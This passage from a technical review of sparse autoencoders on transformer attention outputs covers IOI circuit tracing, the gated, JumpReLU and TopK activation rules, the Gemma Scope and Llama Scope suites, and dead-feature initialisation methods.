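Eight pairs explained 62% of the variance in these terms over 100 prompts. Each pair combines one of four attention features, which include the three from the ablations, with one of two residual-stream features that fire on names after "and". Together, the terms that involve an error from either SAE explained only about 15%.

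The sign of the effect depended on the template. In "Mary and John" prompts, the second name is the repeated one, and the pairs lower the attention to it, as the term "S-inhibition" suggests. In "John and Mary" prompts, the second name is the correct answer, and the pairs raise the attention to it. The S-inhibition heads therefore partly steer attention toward the right name as well as away from the wrong one. The analysis covers one route between two heads, and other S-inhibition and name mover heads may work differently.

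### Layers where the SAEs failed

The lookup table used the weights of head 8.6 directly, so it didn't need the layer 8 SAE, which hurts performance on the task. Before studying any features, the team had replaced each layer's attention output with its SAE reconstruction, without the error term. The average logit difference stayed close to normal for layers 1 to 6 but dropped noticeably for layers 0, 7 and 8.

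In layers 9 to 11 the logit difference rose, but the KL divergence from the original predictions was relatively high, so the SAEs were probably damaging the computation there too. The team suspect, but did not test, that these SAEs miss the features of the negative name mover heads. Those heads normally lower the correct name's logit, so losing their features would increase the logit difference.

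They also spliced in the SAEs for all the layers that contain a given class of heads at once.

| Class of heads | Layers | Did the reconstructions preserve the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0 and 3 | No |
| Previous token | 2 and 4 | Yes |
| Induction | 5 and 6 | Yes |
| S-inhibition | 7 and 8 | No |
| Name mover and negative name mover | 9, 10 and 11 | No |

The team could therefore study the middle of the circuit in terms of features but could not trace it from end to end. They could not easily have predicted this from the loss recovered on ordinary text, which is 99% for the layer 0 SAE and 89% for the layer 11 SAE. They advise anyone starting a circuit analysis to check first whether the SAE destroys information the task needs.

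Their explanation is that the middle layers need only general features, such as one for any repeated token, while the late layers need a separate feature for each name. There are many names and most are rare, so an SAE's training data contains few examples of each. This is plausible, given the name mover features they had found in layer 9. If it is right, the reconstructions should work better for common names than for rare ones, which the team did not check. The explanation also doesn't obviously account for layer 0.

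### Tracing features back through the model

Direct feature attribution (DFA) goes back only one attention layer. In the same study, the team extended it to earlier layers and called the method recursive DFA. With the attention patterns and LayerNorm frozen, everything between two attention layers except the MLPs is linear.

1. Choose an attention feature that is active at some token.

2. Use ordinary DFA to find the source token that contributes most.

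3. Rewrite the residual stream at that token as features from one of Bloom's SAEs, and calculate how much each contributes.

4. Choose one of these residual-stream features and split its own input among the token and position embeddings and the outputs of every earlier attention layer and MLP.

5. If an earlier attention layer contributes, split its output into attention SAE features.

6. Choose one of those features and start again from the source token.

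The team built a public tool that does this for any prompt in GPT-2 small. One example ends "So Dave is a really good friend isn't", after which the model should predict "he". A layer 10 feature that promotes words such as "he" and "his" gets its largest contribution, 0.52, from the token "is". One residual-stream feature at "is" fires on tokens that follow names, and part of its input comes from a layer 2 attention feature for tokens that follow "Dave". The model seems to move information about Dave to "is" and from there to the end of the sentence.

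The route is real but accounts for only a small part of the activation. The traced residual-stream feature contributed 0.06 of the activation's 0.52, less than half as much as the SAE's error term, which contributed 0.13. That feature's largest input came from the layer 5 MLP, and the method cannot trace any further back.

It stops at MLPs because their activation functions are nonlinear. Suppose a neuron outputs the amount by which its total input exceeds 1.5, and two features each supply an input of 1. The output is 0.5. Removing either feature reduces it to zero, so each appears responsible for the whole 0.5, and there is no unique way to divide it between them. Ablating the MLP's inputs still shows what changes, but it doesn't give an exact split. The team hoped that transcoders, which replace an MLP with a sparse and more readable approximation, would provide a way to continue through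 MLPs.

Recursive DFA also can't predict the full effect of removing an earlier feature, because the removal might change the attention patterns that the method holds fixed.

### Other work on feature circuits

Several groups began using attention SAEs to trace circuits at about the same time, including two that Kissane and colleagues mention. Marks and colleagues combined SAEs for attention with SAEs for other parts of the model, and used gradients to estimate how much each feature matters. This takes less compute than ablating features one by one, but it is only an approximation. Ge and colleagues also found features related to "and" in the IOI task, as well as induction features. This makes it less likely that the "and" features were a quirk of one set of SAEs. Kissane and colleagues add the causal tests and the experiments that rule out other positional signals.

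O'Neill and Bui trained SAEs on the outputs of attention heads to identify which heads belong to a circuit, rather than to explain the circuit feature by feature. IOI was one of their test cases.

### Comparison with supervised features

A few useful features do not show how good an SAE is overall, because nobody knows what a perfect dictionary would contain. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) addressed this in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* by building a reference dictionary from what researchers already knew about IOI.

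They described each prompt by three attributes: the correct name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. For each value of an attribute, they computed one feature, the average activation over prompts with that value minus the average over all prompts. A prompt's activation is then approximately the overall average plus the features for its three attribute values.

Suppose the average activation is (1, 1) over all prompts, (3, 1) over prompts whose answer is Mary, and (1, 4) over prompts whose answer is Mike. Subtracting the overall average from the other two gives a Mary feature of (2, 0) and a Mike feature of (0, 3). To change the answer stored in an activation of (3.2, 0.9) from Mary to Mike, one subtracts the Mary feature and adds the Mike feature, which gives (1.2, 3.9).

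If the features are good, the model should now behave as if the prompt had said "Mike". The researchers compared its prediction with the one it made when they inserted the activation from a prompt that did say "Mike". The two agreed more than 80% of the time for edits throughout the circuit. Edits to the repeated name were a weak test, because the prediction often matched without any edit. This dictionary is a demanding standard for SAEs, which have to find their features without knowing the attributes.

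They then trained standard L1 SAEs throughout the circuit, mostly on the outputs of individual heads, with one group trained on IOI prompts and the other on OpenWebText. Most of the OpenWebText SAEs had an L0 between 2 and 12 and recovered 40% to 90% of the loss relative to mean ablation, a stricter baseline than the zero ablation that Kissane and colleagues used. They compared both groups with the supervised dictionary in three ways.

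- **Reconstruction.** They replaced activations with SAE reconstructions to see whether the model could still do the task. They also removed the reconstructed part and kept only the average and the error term, to see whether the task information disappeared with it. The IOI-trained SAEs did significantly worse than the supervised features, though not disastrously, and the OpenWebText SAEs did worse still.

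- **Control.** They changed an attribute by removing some SAE features and adding others, using as few as possible. With two to six changes, the IOI-trained SAEs could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the correct name. The OpenWebText SAEs often needed 32 or more changes, and these edits could come close to replacing the whole reconstruction.

- **Interpretability.** They looked for features that fire when an attribute, or a combination of attributes, has a particular value. They scored the match with F1, which is high only if the feature fires on most of the right prompts and few others. If a feature fires on 50 prompts, 40 of them among the 60 whose answer is Mary, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.67 and its F1 score is 0.73. Both groups of SAEs contained many features with high scores, and these fitted the known roles of the heads.

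The most worrying result for SAEs trained on ordinary text came from a control, in which the researchers trained SAEs on IOI prompts but kept the decoder directions at their random starting values. These SAEs worked about as well for editing as the ones trained on OpenWebText. A dictionary can therefore contain features that match human concepts and still be a poor tool for changing those concepts.

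They also found one reason an SAE may miss an important feature. The queries of name mover head 10.0 contain both the correct name and the repeated name, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. The SAEs learned features for many of the correct names but for few of the repeated ones. The supervised features for correct names were slightly longer vectors, and when the researchers shrank the correct-name part of the activations, the SAEs learned more features for the repeated names. They call this effect feature occlusion. Training pushes an SAE to explain the large parts of an activation, which may not be the parts that affect the model's output most.

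### The steering follow-up

The poor control results depended partly on how the researchers had trained and chosen their SAEs. *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) improved both. For each place in the circuit, the researchers tried four L1 coefficients and saved 14 checkpoints for each, which gave 56 SAEs. They kept the one whose edits came closest to the target activation. Each edit could now change only two features, the same number as a supervised edit.

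The selected SAEs nearly matched the supervised features. Gated SAEs, which compute whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is, did better than the standard design. TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest activations, did better still in most tests, with k set to three to match the three attributes. Choosing features by F1 score worked less well than choosing those that brought the activation closest to its target, so the most useful features for an edit were not always those with the clearest interpretation.

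Across the 56 SAEs at each location, a low L0 correlated more strongly with good edits than the recovered share of the logit difference did. Edits were judged by the distance between activations, not by the model's final behaviour. Still, the result suggests that choosing an SAE by its reconstruction score alone could make editing worse.

Makelov (2024) titled his workshop paper on the study *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, but in the abstract he says TopK SAEs can "almost match" supervised features. In the conference version of the original comparison, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) likewise call gated and TopK SAEs competitive with supervised features.

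These better results all come from SAEs trained on IOI prompts. Standard SAEs trained on OpenWebText still did worse at both reconstruction and control, and the researchers suggest this is because IOI-like sentences are rare in ordinary text. That fits the rare-name explanation for the failures in the late layers. The better results also depended on knowing the task well. The researchers chose SAEs by how closely their edits matched a known target and set k to the known number of attributes, but someone investigating an unfamiliar behaviour wouldn't know the target or the number.

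## 2024 to 2026: larger models

GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, so success there says little about models many times its size. In their June 2024 paper, Kissane and colleagues also reported one SAE for Gemma-2B, an open model from Google with about two billion parameters. (It belongs to the first Gemma generation and is also known as Gemma 1 2B. Gemma 2 2B is a later model.)

### One SAE on Gemma-2B

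The team trained this SAE on the concatenated z of layer 6 in an 18-layer model. It has an L0 of 90 and recovers 75% of the loss. The raters judged 20 of the 30 live features they examined (66%) to be interpretable.

All three figures are worse than those for a typical layer of GPT-2 small. The SAEs differ in too many ways besides model size for this comparison to show that the method gets worse with scale.

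- The Gemma-2B SAE has 16,384 features, the same number as the one for GELU-2L, but its input has 2,048 entries instead of 512. It therefore has 8 features per entry, compared with at least 32 in the earlier SAEs. A narrower dictionary usually reconstructs less accurately at the same L0.
- The team used a different loss, from a recipe that Anthropic had published in April 2024. It multiplies each activation in the L1 penalty by the length of the feature's direction, so the directions no longer need a fixed length.
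- They did not resample dead features, and their learning rate was about a twentieth of the earlier one.
- They trained an SAE for one layer only, and the results for GPT-2 small varied enough between layers that a single one could easily be unrepresentative.

The interpretability figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 83%, which includes the GPT-2 small average of about 80%. The result is best treated as a feasibility check, showing that one night on a single A100 GPU was enough to produce a dictionary in which most of the sampled live features made sense to the raters.

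### Shrinkage

By mid-2024 other researchers had found ways to improve the SAE itself. They first addressed shrinkage, the L1 penalty's tendency to pull activations below their best-fitting values.

A short calculation shows how large the effect is. Suppose only one feature is active, and the activation vector extends a distance a along that feature's direction. As a function of the feature's activation f, the loss is

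(a − f)² + λf

plus a constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives

f = a − λ/2

The loss is lowest when the activation is λ/2 below its accurate value, a. With a = 2 and λ = 0.2, this gives 1.9, the activation in the first section's worked example. The reduction is the same size for weak and strong features, so weak ones lose a larger share. With the same λ, an activation that should be 0.3 becomes 0.2. Raising λ to get a sparser SAE shrinks every remaining activation further.

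Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect with a score that is 1 when the reconstructions have the right length on average and lower when they are too short. Standard SAEs scored below 1, and their scores fell as λ rose. Scaling the activations back up after training does not fully correct this, because the penalty can also distort the directions the SAE learns.

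An SAE's encoder has to detect which features are present and estimate how strong each one is. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty is needed for detection but only adds error to the strength estimates. Gated, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs all promote sparsity without penalizing those estimates.

### Gated, JumpReLU and TopK activation rules

A gated SAE computes two numbers for each feature i:

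πᵢ = wᵢ · (x − b_d) + bᵢ

mᵢ = exp(rᵢ) wᵢ · (x − b_d) + cᵢ

The first number, πᵢ, is a gate, and the second, mᵢ, sets the feature's strength. The feature's activation is ReLU(mᵢ) if πᵢ is above zero, and 0 otherwise. Both are computed with the same direction wᵢ, so each feature needs only two extra parameters, a scale rᵢ and a second bias cᵢ.

The L1 penalty applies only to the positive gate values, so it does not shrink the strengths. But an on-off gate passes no gradient back from the reconstruction error, so the penalty could keep lowering πᵢ with little to counteract it. The loss therefore has a third term, which measures how well the positive gate values alone could reconstruct x through a frozen copy of the decoder. The extra decoder pass increases the computation per training step by 50%.

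A JumpReLU SAE has a single pre-activation zᵢ for each feature and a learned threshold θᵢ:

fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

A gated encoder with a shared direction is mathematically equivalent to this rule, but JumpReLU SAEs train differently. Their penalty is λ times the number of active features, so shrinking an activation from 20 to 2 does not reduce it. That count normally provides no gradient, so training uses a straight-through estimator, which keeps the hard threshold when computing activations but substitutes an approximate gradient when updating θᵢ. The approximation uses activations within a narrow band around the threshold. The thresholds fail to train if the band is too narrow, and reconstruction gets worse if it is too wide.

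A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest activations for each token, so its loss can be just the reconstruction error. The user sets L0 directly, but every token gets the same number of features, even when fewer would be enough.

The table applies the rules to four features with pre-activations of 2.0, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.4.

| Rule | Setting in this example | Activations | What makes it sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
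| ReLU | None | 2.0, 0.5, 0.3, 0 | L1 penalty on all activations |
| Gated | Only the first two gates are open | 2.0, 0.5, 0, 0 | L1 penalty on the gates |
| JumpReLU | Every threshold is 0.4 | 2.0, 0.5, 0, 0 | Penalty on the number of active features |
| TopK | k = 1 | 2.0, 0, 0, 0 | The fixed k |

### Do the new rules help on attention outputs?

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested gated SAEs on attention outputs as well as MLP outputs and the residual stream. They used five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four of Gemma-7B, models several times larger than any in the previous sections. Following the earlier attention work, they took the attention outputs before W_O.

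At every site tested, gated SAEs recovered more of the loss than standard SAEs at the same L0. In typical settings, they needed about half as many active features to match a standard SAE's reconstruction. Gated SAEs take more computation to train, so the team gave the standard SAEs 50% more features to keep the comparison fair. In layer 20 of Gemma-7B, each gated SAE had about 131,000 features and each standard one had about 197,000.

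Features from gated SAEs were not clearly easier to understand. Raters judged 342 features from the two models as interpretable, uninterpretable or maybe interpretable, without knowing which kind of SAE each came from. On a scale from 0 to 2, gated features scored 0.13 higher on average (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26, p = 0.06). The raters were all authors or colleagues with experience of SAE features. Because of a debugging problem, they rated the Gemma-7B attention features separately, so they knew where in the model those features came from.

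*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes JumpReLU SAEs as slightly better than the alternatives at balancing sparsity and reconstruction. It also reproduces an interpretability study from the paper that introduced the design. That study compared JumpReLU, TopK and gated SAEs with 131,000 features on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream in layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Human raters found the three designs about equally interpretable, and automated scores based on a language model's explanations also differed little.

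The newer rules therefore reconstruct more accurately with the same number of features, with little effect on how readable each feature is. So part of the gap between the Gemma-2B SAE and what is possible at that scale probably comes from its L1 penalty.

### Public suites

Few research groups have the resources to train SAEs for every layer of a large model. Storing the activations for one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B takes about 100 tebibytes, and Lieberum and colleagues trained their SAEs with more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. Three large releases now let other researchers study attention outputs without training their own SAEs.

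*Gemma Scope* covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For each attention layer, the team trained one SAE on the concatenated z, as Kissane and colleagues had done. Gemma 2 rescales each attention layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, and z is taken before this rescaling. The suite also includes SAEs for Gemma 2 27B, but only for the residual stream in three layers.

In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. There are two widths at each of four places in all 32 layers, so 64 of the SAEs are for attention. They trained the SAEs with a TopK rule (k = 50), then converted them to a JumpReLU rule with a threshold that keeps an average of 50 features active but lets the number vary between tokens. They did nothing to revive dead features, which they say were rarely a problem.

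They describe the attention site as "the output of each attention layer", which normally means the vector after W_O. If so, a feature's decoder direction has no separate slice for each head, and weight-based head attribution doesn't work. Direct feature attribution would still be possible. Let u be a feature's encoder row and W_h the part of W_O that belongs to head h. Then

u · (W_O z) = Σₕ (W_hᵀ u) · zₕ

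The right side has one exact term per head, so a researcher who records the z vectors can still see which heads activated a feature on a given text.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) extended the Google suite to the five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in *Gemma Scope 2*. They again trained the attention SAEs before W_O on all heads together, and covered every layer of every model. They also released versions of the SAEs fine-tuned on chat data for each model's instruction-tuned counterpart. Google DeepMind announced the release in a December 2025 blog post, also titled *Gemma Scope 2*.

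Their JumpReLU SAEs use a modified penalty that depends on the squared difference between L0 and a chosen target, so the team can set an L0 of 10 or 100 at any site instead of searching for the coefficient that produces it. A second penalty discourages features that fire very often. In the residual stream, a strong version removed every feature that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

| Suite | Models with attention SAEs | Layers | Widths | Attention site |
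|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemma Scope* | Gemma 2 2B | All 26 | 16K and 65K | Before W_O |
| *Gemma Scope* | Gemma 2 9B | All 42 | 16K and 131K | Before W_O |
| *Llama Scope* | Llama-3.1-8B | All 32 | 32K and 128K | Attention-layer output, probably after W_O |
| *Gemma Scope 2* | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | All | 16K and 256K, plus 64K in four layers per model | Before W_O |

Gemma 3 27B is the largest model in these suites with attention SAEs, with over 200 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Attention SAEs can be trained at this scale, but researchers have evaluated them much less thoroughly than residual-stream SAEs. He et al. tested the interpretability of residual-stream features and found that about 10% of those they checked by hand made no sense. McDougall et al. also report interpretability scores for residual-stream SAEs. Gemma 2 9B is the largest model in these studies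 with human ratings of attention features.

*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual-stream SAEs for finding features connected to a model's behavioural traits. Newer suites still include them, such as Qwen-Scope, which Deng and colleagues released in May 2026. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a residual-stream SAE from that suite for Qwen3-1.7B.

### Attention, MLP and residual-stream SAEs compared

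A suite lets researchers compare sites within one model, using SAEs trained by the same method at similar widths. Lieberum and colleagues used two measures. The first, added loss, is the increase in the language model's loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. It doesn't require a choice of baseline, which makes loss recovered misleading across sites. The second, the fraction of variance unexplained, is the SAE's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing the average.

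Residual-stream SAEs consistently added more loss than attention and MLP SAEs, but left about the same fraction of variance unexplained. McDougall and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 3.

Lieberum and colleagues suggest that this reflects the role of each site in the model. Every later layer depends on the residual stream, whereas one attention layer contributes only a small part of it. Suppose the variable part of an attention layer's output has a typical length of 1, and the variable part of the residual stream has a typical length of 10. If both SAEs leave 20% of the variance unexplained, their errors have typical lengths of about 0.45 and 4.5. The attention error then changes the residual stream by less than 5% of its typical variation, while the residual-stream error changes it by about 45%. The lower added loss of attention SAEs therefore doesn't show that attention outputs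 are easier to decompose.

*Llama Scope*, by contrast, reports that residual-stream SAEs generally outperform those at other sites on L0, explained variance and added loss. The paper suggests that some features may be spread over the outputs of several layers. An SAE trained on a single layer's output would receive only a small fraction of such a feature, and that fraction would act as noise in training.

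*Llama Scope* and *Gemma Scope* may disagree partly because they define explained variance differently. *Llama Scope* divides the squared error by the squared length of the activation, without first subtracting the average. Suppose half the activations are (10, 1) and the other half are (10, −1). An SAE that always outputs (10, 0) has a squared error of 1, and the activations have a squared length of 101, so it scores 99% by this formula. The measure in *Gemma Scope* would correctly show that it explains none of the variance. If residual-stream activations have a larger constant part than attention outputs, the *Llama Scope* formula favours residual-stream SAEs.

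This doesn't explain the added loss, which both teams define in the same way. The suites use different models, training rules and probably different attention sites, and any of these might matter. The Gemma result has more support because it holds across two generations of models and has a simple explanation.

In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the reconstruction error of attention SAEs rises quickly over the first few tokens and levels off after about 100, while the error of MLP SAEs peaks at around the tenth token and then falls slightly. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that attention does more when there is more earlier text to draw on, and that MLPs mostly do local work such as recognising short phrases.

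### In-context learning in Gemma 1 2B

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) made the most substantial use of attention SAEs in a larger model. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, they searched Gemma 1 2B for the features behind in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt (such as continuing "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" with "slow"). They trained gated SAEs on the residual stream and attention outputs, and transcoders on the MLPs.

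Earlier researchers had found that averaging the residual stream at the arrow tokens gives a task vector. Adding the antonym task vector to a prompt with no examples makes the model more likely to answer with an antonym. Kharlapenko and colleagues wanted to know what such a vector consists of. Passing it straight through an SAE gave more than ten active features, most of them irrelevant, and the reconstruction had a weaker effect than the original. One reason is that an average over many prompts doesn't resemble the individual activations the SAE was trained on. They therefore adjusted the decomposition in three steps.

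1. They passed the task vector through the SAE and used the resulting activations as starting weights.

2. They rebuilt a vector from these weights, added it to prompts without examples, and measured the model's loss on the correct answers.

3. They changed the weights to reduce that loss plus an L1 penalty on the weights, and repeated the process.

This removed about 70% of the active features while keeping the vector's effect. The remaining features included what the team calls task-execution features. About 90% of their activation falls on arrow tokens, just before the answer. In ordinary text, the antonym feature fires on "and" in the phrase "hot and cold", just before the opposite word. Adding one of these features to the model usually improved performance on that feature's task without affecting unrelated tasks.

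The team then searched for the circuit that activates them. They used gradients to estimate how much each SAE or transcoder feature affects the answers, with separate estimates for each type of token, such as arrows and outputs. They found task-detection features, which fire where an example in the prompt completes the task. About 97% of these features' activation falls on output tokens, such as "cold" after "hot →".

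Only attention can then move the information from an output token to a later arrow. In the circuit, task-detection features connect to task-execution features through attention-output and transcoder features. To test this link, the researchers removed the strongest detection feature for each task and measured the activation of the matching execution feature. It fell substantially for most tasks, though the connection was unusually weak for two tasks. Because the researchers kept the attention patterns fixed, the test shows that heads carry the detection signal forward but not why the arrow attends to those earlier tokens.

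They measured how complete a circuit is with a score called faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

Faithfulness is the circuit's score minus the empty circuit's score, divided by the full model's score minus the empty circuit's score. Each score is the model's performance with only the named parts active. If the full model scores −1, the empty circuit −6 and the circuit −3, faithfulness is 3/5, or 0.6. Each node in a circuit is a feature on one type of token, and circuits of 500 nodes reached an average faithfulness of 0.6. With the ablation restricted to layers 11 and 12, 10 to 60 nodes were enough for the same score.

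The circuits were also specific to their tasks. The team removed the most important nodes for one task until faithfulness on that task fell to 0.3, then tested the other tasks. The removal mainly hurt performance on closely related tasks, such as translation from a different language.

This is a harder problem than indirect object identification, and the model has more than ten times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. The study shows that attention SAEs can help trace a real mechanism at that scale. However, the account is much less compact than the one for GPT-2 small, in which three layer 5 features stood out from hundreds. It also covers only layers 10 to 17. The researchers left out the earlier layers partly because those layers mostly process individual tokens and partly because the gradient estimates were less accurate there.

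## 2025 to 2026: features that never fire

The GPT-2 small results were least consistent on dead features, which made up 5% of the dictionary in layer 4 and 84% in layer 11, even though the team had tried to revive them by resampling. Wider dictionaries have more dead features, and attention layers may need very wide ones if each token that induction can predict needs its own feature. In 2025 and 2026, two research groups traced many dead features to a mismatch between an SAE's random starting weights and the activations it has to reconstruct. One group studied attention outputs and the other studied the residual stream, and they found different mismatches.

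### How many dimensions an activation uses

In *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) measured how many of its dimensions each kind of activation uses. (This is not the group that traced the IOI circuit.) ICML accepted a revised version in 2026 as *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*.

The ordinary rank of a set of vectors counts every direction in which they vary at all, however slightly. Effective rank gives weak directions less weight. To compute it, one subtracts the average activation and applies a singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the activations vary along them. Each direction i has a singular value σᵢ, proportional to the standard deviation along it. Then

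pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If four-dimensional activations have singular values 5, 5, 5 and 5, every p is 0.25, the sum in the exponent is ln 4, and the effective rank is 4. If the singular values are 16, 2, 1 and 1, the p values are 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, the sum is about 0.71, and the effective rank is about 2.03. Both sets of activations have an ordinary rank of 4, but the second behaves more like two-dimensional activations.

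By this measure, attention outputs use about 60% of their dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the effective rank of the attention output is about 2,523 out of 4,096. Five separate samples of 10 million tokens gave almost identical values. An earlier version of the paper counted the directions needed to cover 99% of the variance, which also gave about 60% for attention outputs and over 90% for the other two.

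In the middle layer of GPT-2 small, where each activation has 768 entries, the effective rank is 515 for the attention output (67%), 703 for the MLP output (92%) and 656 for the residual stream (85%). The gap between attention and the residual stream is smaller than in Llama, and in some models it reverses. Qwen3-8B has an effective rank of 2,410 for attention outputs and 2,000 for the residual stream on computer code, and Qwen3-4B has 1,122 and 990 on general text. The gap between attention and MLP outputs is more general, since attention outputs had the lower effective rank in all six of the additional model and dataset pairs that Wang and colleagues report.

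A direction with little variance might still matter to the model, so the team measured the language model's loss after removing all but the strongest directions of an activation. To recover 99% of the loss relative to zero ablation in Llama-3.1-8B, they had to keep 39.1% of the dimensions for the attention output, 95.3% for the MLP output and 96.9% for the residual stream. The zero baseline can't explain why attention needed fewer dimensions than the residual stream, because the last 1% is normally a smaller absolute loss for attention, which makes the test stricter.

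### Why the output is narrower than z

Because W_O maps z to the layer's output, the output's variance along any direction equals the variance of z along the corresponding direction multiplied by the square of how much W_O stretches or shrinks that direction. Wang and colleagues computed both factors for each principal direction of the output. Among the strongest directions, the output's variance closely follows that of z. The steep decline among the weak ones comes mainly from W_O.

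For example, suppose a layer has two heads with one entry each, and the two entries vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Head 1 writes its entry along (1, 0) and head 2 along (0.96, 0.28), which is nearly the same direction. The output has a standard deviation of 1.4 along one principal direction and 0.2 along the other. The effective rank is 2 for z and about 1.46 for the output.

The researchers attribute the narrowing in real models to the same kind of overlap. A standard layer has just enough head entries to fill the residual stream, so when heads write into overlapping parts of it, other parts receive little. They connect the overlap to attention head superposition, in which several heads share a job. That is a reasonable guess, but overlap alone doesn't establish it. The two heads in the example overlap almost completely, yet their entries are independent and could represent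 unrelated things.

### What this means for SAEs trained on z

Kissane and colleagues and the teams behind the two *Gemma Scope* suites trained their attention SAEs on z. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on the projected output, so applying their finding to z is an inference. They also contrast *Gemma Scope* with *Llama Scope* in where the SAEs are placed, which confirms that the attention SAEs in *Llama Scope* come after W_O.

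If W_O causes most of the reduction in effective rank, z should use more of its dimensions than the attention output does, and low effective rank should cause fewer dead features in SAEs trained on z. The 5% of features that are dead in layer 4 of GPT-2 small fit this. The 84% in layer 11 would need another explanation, unless z itself has unusually low effective rank in that layer.

However, a z-trained SAE might keep its features alive partly by describing variation that hardly reaches the rest of the model. In the two-head example, both directions of z have the same variance, so the SAE's loss weights errors in them equally. But W_O passes one direction to the residual stream at a seventh of the strength of the other. One could test both inferences by training two SAEs on the same layer, one on each side of W_O, and comparing their dead features and the loss they add.

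### Low rank and dead features

Wang and colleagues evaluated the 32,768-feature SAEs in *Llama Scope*, all of which have an L0 of about 50. They counted a feature as dead if it never fired in 10 million tokens. The lower an activation's effective rank, the more dead features its SAE tended to have. The *Llama Scope* team had written that dead features were rarely a problem, which seems too optimistic for the attention SAEs.

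They then trained new SAEs with different widths and L0 values on three layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the share of dead features at a width of 32,768.

| Layer and site | Effective rank | Dead at L0 = 32 | Dead at L0 = 64 | Dead at L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90% | 76% | 57% |
| 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 15, attention output | 2,506 | 80% | 55% | 26% |
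| 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 46% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70% | 57% | 39% |
| 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

At every setting, the attention SAEs had many more dead features than the residual-stream SAEs. Effective rank is a poorer guide to dead features when comparing layers within one site, so another factor must be involved. At an L0 of 128, the attention SAE for layer 23 had more dead features than the one for layer 15, even though its activations had a higher effective rank. The residual streams of layers 15 and 23 have nearly equal effective ranks, but at an L0 of 32, 46% of features were dead in the layer 15 SAE and 0.3% in the layer 23 SAE.

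Widening the dictionary doesn't solve the problem. For the layer 15 attention output at an L0 of 64, going from 16,384 to 65,536 features raised the share of dead features from 42% to 67%. The larger dictionary was four times as wide but had only about 2.2 times as many live features.

### Active subspace initialisation

If features die because they start out pointing in the wrong directions, better starting directions should keep them alive. Wang and colleagues' method, active subspace initialisation, changes only the weights an SAE starts with.

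1. Take a batch of activations and subtract the average.

2. Apply a singular value decomposition and keep the directions with the largest singular values. The team usually kept 768 of the 4,096 directions in Llama-3.1-8B.

3. Give every feature a random decoder direction, as usual.

4. Project each of these onto the chosen directions, which removes any component outside them.

5. Set each feature's encoder row equal to its decoder direction, so that the feature initially responds to the same pattern it writes.

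6. Train normally. Nothing keeps the features inside the subspace after this point.

Suppose activations have three dimensions and hardly vary along the third. A feature that starts at (0.6, 0, 0.8) points mostly along that dimension. The projection turns it into (0.6, 0, 0), so its activation now depends only on the part of the input that varies.

For the layer 15 attention output, the team compared this with standard TopK training and with AuxK, an extra loss term that trains inactive features to reconstruct what the SAE misses. Each SAE had 32,768 features, with 50 active per token. The figures are averages over three runs.

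| Training method | Dead features | Normalised reconstruction error | Added language-model loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 16,144 | 0.334 | 0.0084 |
| TopK with AuxK | 55 | 0.322 | 0.0080 |
| TopK with active subspace initialisation | 4 | 0.317 | 0.0078 |

Nearly half the dictionary's features went from dead to active, but the reconstruction error fell by only 5%. In layer 7, where 79% of the features had been dead, it fell by 12%. This fits the GPT-2 small results, where dead features had taken up much of the dictionary without ruining the reconstruction.

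Two controls support the explanation. Projecting the starting directions onto a random subspace of the same size made every metric worse, so the benefit comes from choosing the right subspace. The method also made little difference on the residual stream, whose activations already fill most of their dimensions.

In layer 7, however, the method left 5,308 features dead, compared with 98 for AuxK, although its reconstruction error was still lower. The researchers suggest that 768 directions were too many for a layer with such a low effective rank. The method also did little for SAEs that start with many active features and reduce the number during training, because the feature directions drift out of the subspace in the early phase. *Llama Scope* used such a schedule, so the new starting weights alone would probably not have been enough to prevent its dead features.

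The team also applied the idea to He, Wang and colleagues' replacement for attention layers, which is built from thousands of small heads. The share of dead parameters fell from 68.4% to 40.5%, and the reconstruction error fell from 0.130 to 0.121.

### One million features

The most striking result is for SAEs with a million features, where the share of dead features fell from 87% to under 1%, raising the number of live features from about 130,000 to about 990,000. At that width, the starting weights alone still left many features dead, more than AuxK did, and the team got below 1% only by also replacing the optimizer.

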